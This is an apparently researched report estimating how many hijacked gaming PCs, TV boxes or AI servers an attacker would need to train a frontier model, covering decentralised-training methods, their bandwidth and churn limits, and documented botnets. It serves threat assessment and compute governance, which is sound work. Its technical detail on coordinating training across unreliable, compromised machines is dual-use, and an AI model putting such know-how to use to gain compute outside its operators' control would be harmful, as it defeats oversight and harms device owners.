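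The project's total also includes every device that had returned results in the previous 50 days, and many of those were off at any given moment. Folding@home also didn't use all the available speed. Volunteers joined so quickly that the organisers could not prepare enough work for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined*.

Gensyn puts the number of volunteer devices at 2 million, which means an average of 0.6 to 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. At that rate the run would take 48 to 96 million devices, several times the count for gaming PCs. Part of the difference arises because hardware has improved since 2020 and because Folding@home's simulations can't make full use of the circuits that speed up 16-bit training. But part of it would also apply to a botnet, which would include many weak machines, as a crowd of volunteers does.

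Graphics cards supplied most of Folding@home's computing power. On 25 March 2020, the project had 4.63 million processor cores and about 436,000 graphics processors. At PC Gamer's speed per core, the processor cores together would supply about 0.23 exaFLOPS, less than a third of the total by either count.

The attacker's 13 million machines can also be compared with all the world's graphics processors. The early 2023 estimate from AI Impacts puts their combined speed at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. This is peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic, and an RTX 5070 reaches 3.09 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the same measure. The world's graphics processors of 2023 were therefore equal to about 128 million RTX 5070s, or 45 to 250 million across the range. An attacker who captured only RTX 5070s would need 10.4 million of them for the run, which is 8% of the central estimate and between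 4% and 23% across the range.

AI Impacts included data-centre chips, so the attacker's share of household cards alone would have been higher. But people have since bought nearly four more years' worth of cards, which would lower the share. Epoch AI's newer estimates of the world's AI chips don't help because they leave out Nvidia's gaming cards. Based only on these figures, the run would take roughly one in ten of the world's good graphics cards, though that could be wrong by a factor of three either way.

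### Mistakes that change the count

The easiest mistake is to compare speeds measured in different number formats. The RTX 5070, a household graphics card, has a dense 16-bit speed of 61.7 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the H100's 989 trillion. Nvidia lists the card at 988 trillion for AI, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed by skipping multiplications when half the numbers in a model are zero. Ordinary training can't use sparsity. Using 988 trillion in the formula would cut the count from 10.4 million machines to 650,000.

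The H100's listed speed is also easy to misread. Nvidia's data sheet gives its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* explains. The chip's 8-bit speed without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so whether the number is right depends on the format. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) avoids the problem by using 16-bit speeds throughout, to match the way OpenAI trained GPT-4.

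Analysts also have to count operations the same way for the model and the chip. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. Counting them as one FLOP for the model but two for the chip would halve the estimated number of machines.

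Mistaking peak speed for achieved speed makes a bigger difference. Dividing 5.8 × 10¹⁹ by a gaming card's peak of 5 × 10¹³ gives 1.2 million machines instead of 12.9 million. Also using the RTX 5070's 4-bit speed would give 59,000 machines, which would suggest that a fairly modest botnet could train a frontier model.

The required number of machines is hard to compare with the size of a real botnet, because researchers often measure a botnet by counting the internet addresses that contact it. This count can be too high, since an internet provider may give a home a new address every few days. If every machine changed address daily, 13 million addresses seen over 100 days could come from only 130,000 machines. The count can also be too low, because all the computers in a home or office may share one address. Researchers also can't tell from an address count how many of the machines have a graphics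 card.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The next table covers only gaming PCs and gives a range for each input. In the last column, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low count | Middle | High count | Machines if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, C (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2.6 to 26 million |
| Length of run, t (days) | 180 | 100 | 90 | 7 to 14 million |
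| Peak speed, s (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 to 32 million |
| Utilisation, u | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10 to 26 million |
| Availability, a | 50% | 30% | 15% | 8 to 26 million |
| Machines, all inputs together | 320,000 | 13 million | 290 million | – |

The low count would require an exceptionally lucky and able attacker. Their training methods would have to be as efficient as Anthropic's, and every machine they captured would need a graphics card about as fast as an RTX 5080, a high-end model. They would also have to run those cards as efficiently as Meta runs its data centres, for half of every day, over six months. The high count is just as extreme in the other direction, because it assumes old cards that are switched off or waiting for data most of the time. A few million to a few tens of millions of machines is a more realistic estimate than either.

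If the hijacked machines are gaming PCs, training compute is the input that most changes the number needed, by a factor of ten. It is also the only input that depends as much on the attacker's skill at designing models as on the hardware. The kind of machine matters more than any input in the table. Using laptops that have only a CPU instead of gaming PCs multiplies the number needed by 60, and using routers multiplies it by 9,000.

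## Whether scattered machines can train one model together

Several groups have trained a single model on scattered machines over the ordinary internet. But Covenant-72B, the largest such run as of March 2026, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and it ran on data-centre chips. The count of 13 million gaming PCs assumes that the machines' speeds add up, but many copies of a model that train apart learn less from the same computation than one copy would. Allowing for that raises the count to perhaps 130 million, though this figure extrapolates far beyond any test.

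### Why training needs constant exchange

Folding@home could use a huge number of home computers because each one worked independently. Each computer received a piece of a simulation, calculated for hours and sent back a result. Bitcoin mining machines also work independently, each trying numbers until one passes a test.

In ordinary training, each replica (a full copy of the model) works out changes to its weights from its share of a batch of text, and the next step can't begin until every replica has received the average of those changes. The update contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues point out in *Agora* (2026) that links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while internet connections carry hundreds of megabits.

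Jaime Sevilla calculates the effect in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). His example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

1. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, in batches of 63 million. That makes about 235,000 updates.
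2. Each update has 671 billion numbers of 32 bits. A machine has to send its own update and receive the combined one, which comes to 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, that takes about 8 days.
4. Repeating it 235,000 times takes about 5,000 years.

On the same connections, machines could exchange updates within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

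### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for this, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

1. All the replicas start with the same weights.
2. Each replica trains alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps.
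3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights. The difference contains everything it has learned since the last exchange.
4. The machines average these differences and use the average to update the shared weights. They also carry over part of the change from earlier rounds, which keeps the model moving in a consistent direction.
5. Every replica loads the new shared weights and starts again.

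According to Sevilla, replicas can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. Training DeepSeek-V3 would then take 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the time spent on them would fall from 5,000 years to about 11.

Machines can also compress what they send by rounding each number from 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2, and by sending only the largest changes. Each machine stores what it leaves out and adds it to its next update.

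Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did all of this. They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, which would normally take 131,072 bits each. From each block they sent only the 64 largest values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits, or 146 times fewer. For DeepSeek-V3, this compression would cut one exchange from 8 days to 82 minutes, and 470 exchanges would take 27 days. Nobody has shown that a large model trains well with both 500 solo steps and such heavy compression. Lidin and colleagues used 30 solo steps, and with that number DeepSeek-V3's exchanges would take about 15 months in total.

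The third remedy is to keep training while the data travels. In a variant called Streaming DiLoCo, the machines exchange one part of the weights at a time and continue computing. Agora, a system by Avraham and colleagues, works similarly. Every 20 steps, its machines average 5% of their weights in the background, so they cover the whole model once every 400 steps. Each machine's weights have changed by the time an average arrives. Overwriting them would erase the latest progress, so the software adds the correction to the current weights instead.

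Training a large model with uncompressed updates requires a fast connection, even if the updates are exchanged infrequently. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model with updates exchanged every 300 steps. Training would need 700 megabits per second to keep the chips busy just half the time, nearly 12 times Sevilla's figure for a home upload.

### Splitting the model

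DiLoCo requires every replica to hold the whole model, which no home PC could do for a frontier model. The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes some text and sends its output to the machine with the next layers, and so on to the last. Corrections then travel back along the same route.

SWARM, a 2023 method, adapts the pipeline to unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same layers, and the software sends each piece of work to a free one, favouring faster machines and skipping any that have failed. SWARM's developers used it to train a model with a billion parameters on modest graphics processors. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) puts the loss of speed compared with centralised training at roughly 20%.

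Pipelines work better for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the computation within each machine, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

The traffic is still heavy. In Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained with Agora, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at each boundary between machines. That is 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Their company, Pluralis Research, had developed a method called Protocol Models to reduce this traffic. It restricts the layers to outputs that can be compressed from 5,120 numbers per token to about 51 without losing information. The receiving machine can then reconstruct the full output exactly, and the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

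### The runs so far

The table lists the main runs. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimates based on the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | more than 800 nodes | – |
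| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | on average 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed nodes, mostly with consumer cards | 3.1 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that decentralised training can produce a decent model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7%. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, despite being trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

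Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues report limiting connections to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those limits look too low. With their compression settings, each group's update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes rather than 70 seconds. The limits were probably in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and beyond nearly all home connections.

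The network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter run by April 2026, according to BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training it after about two days to save money. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents the run as a test of whether the system works at that size. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 parts, and it trained about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. The chips were in five American data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, 14 times Sevilla's figure for a home.

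Another test used a 107-billion-parameter model on 20 groups of eight data-centre chips. 0G, a decentralised AI company, reports that the method processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for ordinary training over the same network.

Pluralis-8B is the closest test of what a hijacker would attempt. For 40 days in May and June 2026, people contributed machines over the internet, and the run continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Avraham and colleagues report that it got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a centralised H100 system. Their figures imply a utilisation of about 22%, between the 30% and the more cautious 15% considered earlier for gaming PCs. At 22%, the base count rises from 13 million machines to about 18 million.

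An earlier open run by Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. The run was much further from the target in speed than in number of machines. It averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 6,500 times that.

### The distribution loss

The base count leaves out the distribution loss, D. The best evidence for its size comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models with one, two, four and eight replicas and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

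With 2.4 billion parameters, the error was 2.317 for one replica and 2.351 for eight. The difference is only 1.5%, but error falls so slowly as models grow that even a small gap is expensive to close. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

error ≈ 19.2 × P^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here P is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. To cancel the effect of M, the developer has to increase P by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985). The researchers trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of P. The increase in P therefore multiplies the compute by M^0.236, or about 1.6 for eight replicas.

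Sevilla, using the same paper, puts the factor at 1.5. If compute keeps growing by that factor with every eightfold increase in replicas, then D = M^0.195, which is about 6 for 10,000 replicas.

The hijacker's case is harder to calculate, because adding machines to make up for the loss also adds replicas, which increases the loss. If G machines together hold one replica, the number of machines N has to satisfy:

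N = 12.9 million × (N ÷ G)^0.195

If every machine held its own replica (G = 1), D would be about 53 and the attacker would need about 680 million machines. With 1,000 machines per replica, D would be about 10 and the attacker would need about 130 million machines, forming 130,000 replicas. The next table shows how much these estimates depend on the assumed loss at eight replicas.

| Basis for the loss | D for 8 replicas | D for 10,000 replicas | Machines needed, one per replica | Machines needed, 1,000 per replica |
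|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured errors at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.3 | 3.7 | 190 million | 62 million |
| Sevilla's figure | 1.5 | 6 | 680 million | 130 million |
| Formula of Charles and colleagues | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2 billion | 240 million |

All these counts extrapolate far beyond any test. The study used at most eight replicas, and 130,000 is about 16,000 times as many. The true loss could be smaller, because it shrank as models grew. Eight replicas raised the error by 3.9% compared with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1% at 2.4 billion. However, the improvement may already have levelled off, since the gap for four replicas was about 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues also found that some other formulas predicted the error better, and they left the right one as an open problem.

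Giving every machine its own replica of the model would not work even if each had enough memory, because the training text would run out after a handful of steps. If 680 million replicas each processed one passage of 4,096 tokens, a single step would use 2.8 trillion tokens, nearly a fifth of all the text used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A thousand machines per replica is more realistic, since the memory OpenAI needed to train GPT-4 would fill more than 800 gaming cards. But this figure assumes that a thousand home PCs can work as one fast machine, and Orion-100B was split into only 16 parts. A pipeline can't have more parts than the model has layers, and Orion-100B has 90. To use 1,000 machines, an attacker would have to divide individual layers, which Avraham and colleagues avoided because the machines would have to exchange much more data. Some models contain many separate "experts" that different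 machines could hold, but Long found no practical demonstration of one such scheme, Learning@home, beyond 257 million parameters.

Even the 130 million figure is about equal to all the world's graphics processors in early 2023, measured in RTX 5070s.

### Why hijacked home PCs are worse than volunteers' machines

Organisers of voluntary training runs can turn away unsuitable machines. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Pluralis-8B accepted ordinary graphics cards but required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Its organisers had estimated that each machine would need 113 to 186 megabits per second, and in their tests, exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits per second. Sevilla's typical home connection, at 60 megabits per second,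 would have been too slow to qualify.

A hijacker who set the same requirement would lose most of their machines. At 113 megabits per second for 7.2 hours a day, each PC would also move about 370 gigabytes daily, which its owner or internet provider might well notice.

Sudden departures would be far more common among hijacked PCs than in Pluralis-8B, which lost about 15 machines a day. If each of 13 million hijacked PCs is available for one stretch a day, about 150 leave every second, and as many return with outdated weights. In Pluralis-8B, a returning machine had to receive averaged weights for 400 steps and then train for another 100 before its work counted. At roughly 50 seconds per step, that took about seven hours. A gaming PC that is free for 7.2 hours a day would spend almost all of that time catching up. An attacker could shorten the process, but machines with outdated weights would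 then set back the shared model's training.

Training can tolerate some missing updates. In smaller tests by Avraham and colleagues, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in an exchange. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a different method and found that quality dropped sharply when less than about 60% of updates arrived in time. Both thresholds come from small models. They count only machines in the run at the time, so 30% availability would not by itself breach either one. Quality would be at risk if owners reclaimed too many PCs during an exchange.

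Machines can also return wrong numbers, either because a graphics card is faulty or because a security researcher has found the malware and is sabotaging the training. Lidin and colleagues checked whether each update improved the model on a small sample of text, and limited the influence of unusually large updates. On average, 24.4 groups submitted updates and the system used 16.9, partly because it accepted no more than 20. Checking a few dozen groups is manageable, but checking millions of PCs would itself take a lot of computing power. There are mathematical guarantees against sabotage, including one that holds when up to about 9% of the machines are malicious, but Long notes that they don't extend to split models.

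Pluralis dealt with these problems partly by using 44 of its own machines, going by the numbers Avraham and colleagues give for each part of the model. Only company machines held the first and last layers, and only they averaged the weights. Every contributor also had to accept incoming connections, which many home PCs can't do without a change of settings. A hijacker would need a similar core of fast, reliable machines, and defenders could stop the whole run by finding and shutting down that core.

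### Practice answers for reinforcement learning

Home machines are better suited to part of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes many answers to each problem, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the chip time, and each machine can do it alone.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 nodes wrote answers with a copy of QwQ-32B, an existing model, and sent them to a smaller group of machines that updated the weights. The nodes didn't have to wait for each update, because answers from a version two to five steps old are still useful. The software also discarded sets of answers that were all equally good or bad, because the model can't learn from them. Epoch AI reports that, as a result, the scattered nodes did four times as much computation as the machines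 that updated the weights.

If a machine disappears in this arrangement, the run loses only a few answers. Wrong answers are also easier to catch than wrong updates, because software can score an answer again. Pretraining, the first stage, has neither advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a large share of the compute in a future frontier run would go to practice answers and artificial training data, which would leave less for pretraining, the stage least suited to scattered machines.

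But each machine still has to run the model. At 16 bits per weight, QwQ-32B takes up 64 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of an RTX 5070. Downloading a new version at 100 megabits per second would take almost an hour and a half. Frontier models are much larger. Splitting the model among several PCs would solve the memory problem but bring back the constant traffic between them.

The quality of a model trained this way is also uncertain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been a general weakness in reinforcement learning methods. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised system.

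Adapting a finished model is easier than pretraining one, even when the machines have to exchange updates. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) presents a method for further training open-weight models on scattered consumer GPUs, and reports results at least as good as those of uncompressed training. An attacker taking this approach would need an existing model, and the quality of the result would largely depend on the quality of that model.

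### Whether frontier scale is feasible

Sevilla thinks that decentralised training at frontier scale is technically feasible. INTELLECT-1's only remedies were 100 solo steps and 8-bit updates. Rounding to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the numbers would cut traffic another eightfold, allowing a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Sevilla estimates that hiding the exchanges behind computation would allow a model twice as large again, raising the compute another fourfold.

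Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute. With Covenant-72B's stronger compression, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁶, within the range of frontier runs. So the argument about bandwidth is plausible for participants like those in INTELLECT-1, each with eight H100s. But it depends on combining methods that developers have mostly tested separately and at smaller scale, and Sevilla himself expects some of them to fail.

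He treats unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants as solvable engineering problems, and events since 2024 partly support him. Long listed five properties that a decentralised system would need: low traffic, a split model, freedom for machines to come and go, tolerance of mixed hardware and resistance to sabotage. No system had all five at the time. Agora now has the first four, but it resists sabotage by letting the company decide who may join. Macrocosmos's first open run, with a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks.

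Researchers also disagree about how many replicas are useful. Cruz argues that adding full replicas brings diminishing returns after a couple of dozen, and he sees no practical way to train a frontier model this way. He has an interest in that conclusion because he develops the competing method of splitting the model, but measurements by Charles and colleagues lend his argument some support. Cruz also recalls a leading researcher comparing decentralised pretraining to "fighting gravity".

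Doubts about the quality of decentralised models have weakened. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* noted in 2025 that these models scored below others of the same size, but Covenant-72B has since matched a centralised model of its size. Sevilla estimates that even INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a centralised model trained with similar compute.

Sevilla's conclusion is about people who pool their hardware willingly, and he doubts that even they will gather enough this decade. They can pay for fast connections, keep their machines on, and train longer to make up for the distribution loss. A hijacker can't count on being able to do any of these.

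## What attackers have hijacked, and how long they kept it

No documented botnet has come close to the computing power of a frontier training run. BadBox 2.0, one of the largest, had more than 10 million devices, compared with the 13 million gaming PCs in the base count. But they were mainly cheap Android television boxes, and 10 million of those would match only about 800 H100s, while the run needs 195,000. Police have accused individuals of controlling millions of devices, so one person can apparently do it, though nobody is known to have hijacked good graphics cards on anything like that scale.

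### The largest botnets on record

The last column of this table estimates each botnet's peak computing power as if its machines were present-day hardware. It uses the earlier peak speeds of 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for a PC without a graphics card and 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a television box. This overstates the computing power of Conficker and Mariposa, because the PCs of 2009 were much slower.

| Botnet | Active | Size and method of counting | Devices | Operator | End | Peak speed (FLOP/s) |
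|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | from November 2008 | 4.6 million internet addresses in spring 2009 | Windows PCs | unidentified gang | defenders took control of most of it in early 2009 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mariposa | found in May 2009 | 12.7 million internet addresses | Windows PCs | three men in Spain | defenders cut it off in December 2009; arrests in February 2010 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 911 S5 | 2014 to July 2022 | "millions" of PCs, with 19 million internet addresses over the whole period | Windows home PCs | one man and some helpers, allegedly | arrest and seizures in May 2024 | under 10¹⁹ |
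| BadBox 2.0 | 2023 to 2025 | over 10 million devices, by Google's count | television boxes and other Android devices | unnamed criminal group | Google blocked its apps and sued in July 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Aisuru | late 2024 to March 2026 | no separate count; over 3 million devices together with Kimwolf and two others | video recorders, cameras, routers | unnamed | police seized its servers | under 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for all four |
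| Kimwolf | October 2025 to March 2026 | over 1.8 million devices, by researchers' count | television boxes and tablets | one 23-year-old, allegedly | police seized its servers; arrest in May 2026 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| XCPE | until November 2026 | 1.3 million television boxes, plus access to an estimated 10 million other devices | television boxes and other Android devices | the boxes' manufacturer, according to Google | Google took down its servers | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
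| ResHydra | reported in 2025 | tens of millions of machines, by Nokia's estimate | unknown | unknown | unknown | 5 × 10¹⁷ or more |

Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a network that criminals used mainly for advertising fraud. Jacobs's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* reports that it had grown from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023.

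The XCPE botnet is the largest new case of 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Google cut ties with Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, after concluding that the company had put malware on the boxes it sold. Google expected the takedown to cut the network off from another 10 million devices, including karaoke machines and telehealth equipment. The founder of Synthient, which helped with the investigation, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

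ResHydra may be even larger, but much less is known about it. A ResHydra of 50 million machines would supply 6.5% of the speed the training run needs if they were all laptops, and about 2% if they were all television boxes.

Among the better-documented botnets, 911 S5 would have been the most useful for training a model, because it consisted of PCs. If each of its 19 million addresses had belonged to a separate PC, and all had been infected at the same time, they would have supplied 2.5% of the speed needed. BadBox 2.0 would have supplied about 0.4% and Kimwolf less than 0.1%.

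These shares are based only on ordinary processors, but some of the PCs in 911 S5 must have had gaming cards. If one PC in ten had one, the average machine would do about seven times as much work, and 19 million of them would reach 17% of the target. With the same share of gaming cards, an attacker would need about 112 million PCs for the whole run, and more than a billion after allowing for the distribution loss.

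Kimwolf's attacks also give a rough idea of how much data hijacked devices can send. The largest reached nearly 30 terabits per second (Krebs on Security, 2026). Divided among 1.8 million devices, that is about 17 megabits per second each, though the average would be higher if the operator didn't use all of them. Pluralis estimated that each machine in its training run would need 113 to 186 megabits per second.

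### Addresses and machines

Most of the older figures count internet addresses rather than machines. The Conficker Working Group, the defenders who tracked the Conficker botnet, counted 4.6 million, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. By July 2009 the group was seeing 5.5 million active addresses, according to InternetNews' *Researchers*. eWeek's *conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises* reports that security companies' estimates went as high as 9 million, while Kaspersky, which watched only the machines that passed updates directly to one another, saw 200,652 addresses in a day.

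Defenders logged 223 million different Conficker addresses over all of 2009, about 40 times the number active in July. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that address counts can misstate the number of infected machines by a factor of ten within days.

Sality, another botnet of PCs, shows a similar gap between addresses and machines. Investigators have linked it to more than 11 million addresses, but it had at most one million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). If the same ratio applied to Mariposa, its 12.7 million addresses would represent about 1.2 million machines. Mariposa's true figure is probably higher, because Sality had two decades to accumulate addresses and Mariposa's investigators counted for a much shorter time.

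Newer estimates usually count devices, but they are also uncertain. Google estimates that NetNut, a network that rented out household internet connections, had at least 2 million devices, but calls such estimates extremely challenging. IPIDEA, a similar network that Google disrupted in January 2026, had "millions" of devices, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*.

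Adding these networks' totals together would count many devices more than once. Aisuru, Kimwolf and the two botnets that police disrupted with them competed for the same vulnerable devices. The malware on XCPE's boxes installed software for several rental networks at once, so one box could appear in each network's total.

### Botnets run by one person

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with using a botnet to knock the social network X offline. Jacobs reports that the case freed up to 95,000 hijacked machines. Even if all of them were television boxes, their combined computing power would equal that of only about eight H100s.

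Kimwolf was about 19 times as large. Researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin counted more than 1.8 million infected devices by December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. The suspect may have had help, because the researchers also linked the botnet to the operators of Aisuru.

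The 911 S5 case is the only one of the three in which the alleged ringleader held millions of PCs. In *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses a 35-year-old man of managing the network through about 150 rented servers. He allegedly earned about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 by selling access to the PCs' internet connections. The indictment mentions accomplices, and the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on two other people, so he wasn't entirely alone either.

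All three cases rest on allegations, but it is at least plausible that one person could run a botnet of a few million devices. Doing so doesn't take exceptional ability either. Panda Security, which helped shut down Mariposa, concluded that the three men behind it did not have advanced hacking skills. The Register's *How FBI, police busted massive botnet* (2010) quotes one of the company's advisers, who blamed the quality of the malware by then available to unskilled criminals.

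Controlling devices is much easier than training a model on them, though. An operator can attack a website by sending every device the same short command and ignoring those that fail to respond. In a training run, the devices would have to coordinate constantly, and none of these operators is known to have attempted one.

### Hijacked AI servers

An attacker who hijacked AI servers would need far fewer machines. A typical server for large models holds eight H100s and does as much training work as about 530 hijacked gaming PCs. About 24,000 such servers would supply the 195,000 H100s the run needs. Each server could also hold a much larger part of the model, which would reduce the losses from splitting it across machines.

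Criminals already hijack machines of this kind. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign against servers running Ray, free software that divides AI work among many machines. Their company, Oligo Security, found more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand in early 2024. The count includes some decoys that researchers had set up. The attackers had compromised only a portion of the exposed servers, and Oligo does not say how many.

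An attacker who captured all 230,000 servers would have more than enough computing power for the run if each had an H100, but most were probably much weaker. The attackers' software gave its top rating to any machine with at least eight processor cores, which many desktop PCs have.

Some of the victims had powerful hardware. The attackers looked for Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and took over one cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. If all of that rent went to A100s, the cluster would have had roughly 85 to 150 of them. An A100 has about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, so the cluster would match at most 50 H100s. The attacker would need about 4,000 such clusters to match a frontier lab.

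The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which brings in money from the first day and doesn't require the machines to work together. Training a model earns nothing until the run ends. Rival gangs had also broken into many of the same servers and were shutting down one another's mining software. Such interference would badly disrupt a training run. On one server the attackers could reach 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets, which may have been worth more to them than the server's processors.

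PoeLLM, a botnet that began in April 2026, had infected more than 3,400 servers by October. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most ran AI software such as Ollama, which runs open-weight models, or LiteLLM, which passes requests on to models elsewhere. A server that only passes on requests doesn't need a graphics processor. Hundreds of other victims were running a PDF converter or a programming tool. If every infected server had held one H100, the botnet would have had 1.7% of what the run needs. With eight each, it would have had 14%, but nothing suggests it had close to that many.

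Owners of expensive chips also have more reason to watch their machines than owners of television boxes do. Even at $3 an hour each, the low end of the price range for the older A100, renting 195,000 H100s would cost about $14 million a day. Over 100 days, paying customers would lose about $1.4 billion of computing time.

A seller on an underground forum has offered software that would turn a botnet into an AI service. According to *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026), the seller promises that the software will sort hijacked machines by their processors, graphics cards and access to AI models, then give each one suitable work. The seller provided no code or evidence that the software runs, and Morag's company, Flare, found no other trace of it. Morag considers the claims technically credible because criminals have used nearly all the separate parts before, though Flare sells monitoring of such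 forums and so has some interest in taking the offer seriously. Even if the claims are true, the software would run finished models and crack passwords, but the seller doesn't offer to train a model.

### Replacing the machines that drop out

An attacker has to keep a botnet at full size for the length of the run, while owners clean, replace or throw away their machines. Suppose that the botnet loses half its machines every h days and the attacker replaces them as they go. The number of new machines needed each day is then:

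N × ln 2 ÷ h

With 13 million machines and h = 30, that is about 300,000 a day. Over 100 days the attacker would have to capture 30 million machines on top of the original 13 million. The next table shows how the figures change with the rate of loss.

| Time to lose half the machines | New machines needed per day | Machines captured in total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.3 million | 142 million |
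| 30 days | 300,000 | 43 million |
| 90 days | 100,000 | 23 million |
| 2 years | 12,000 | 14 million |

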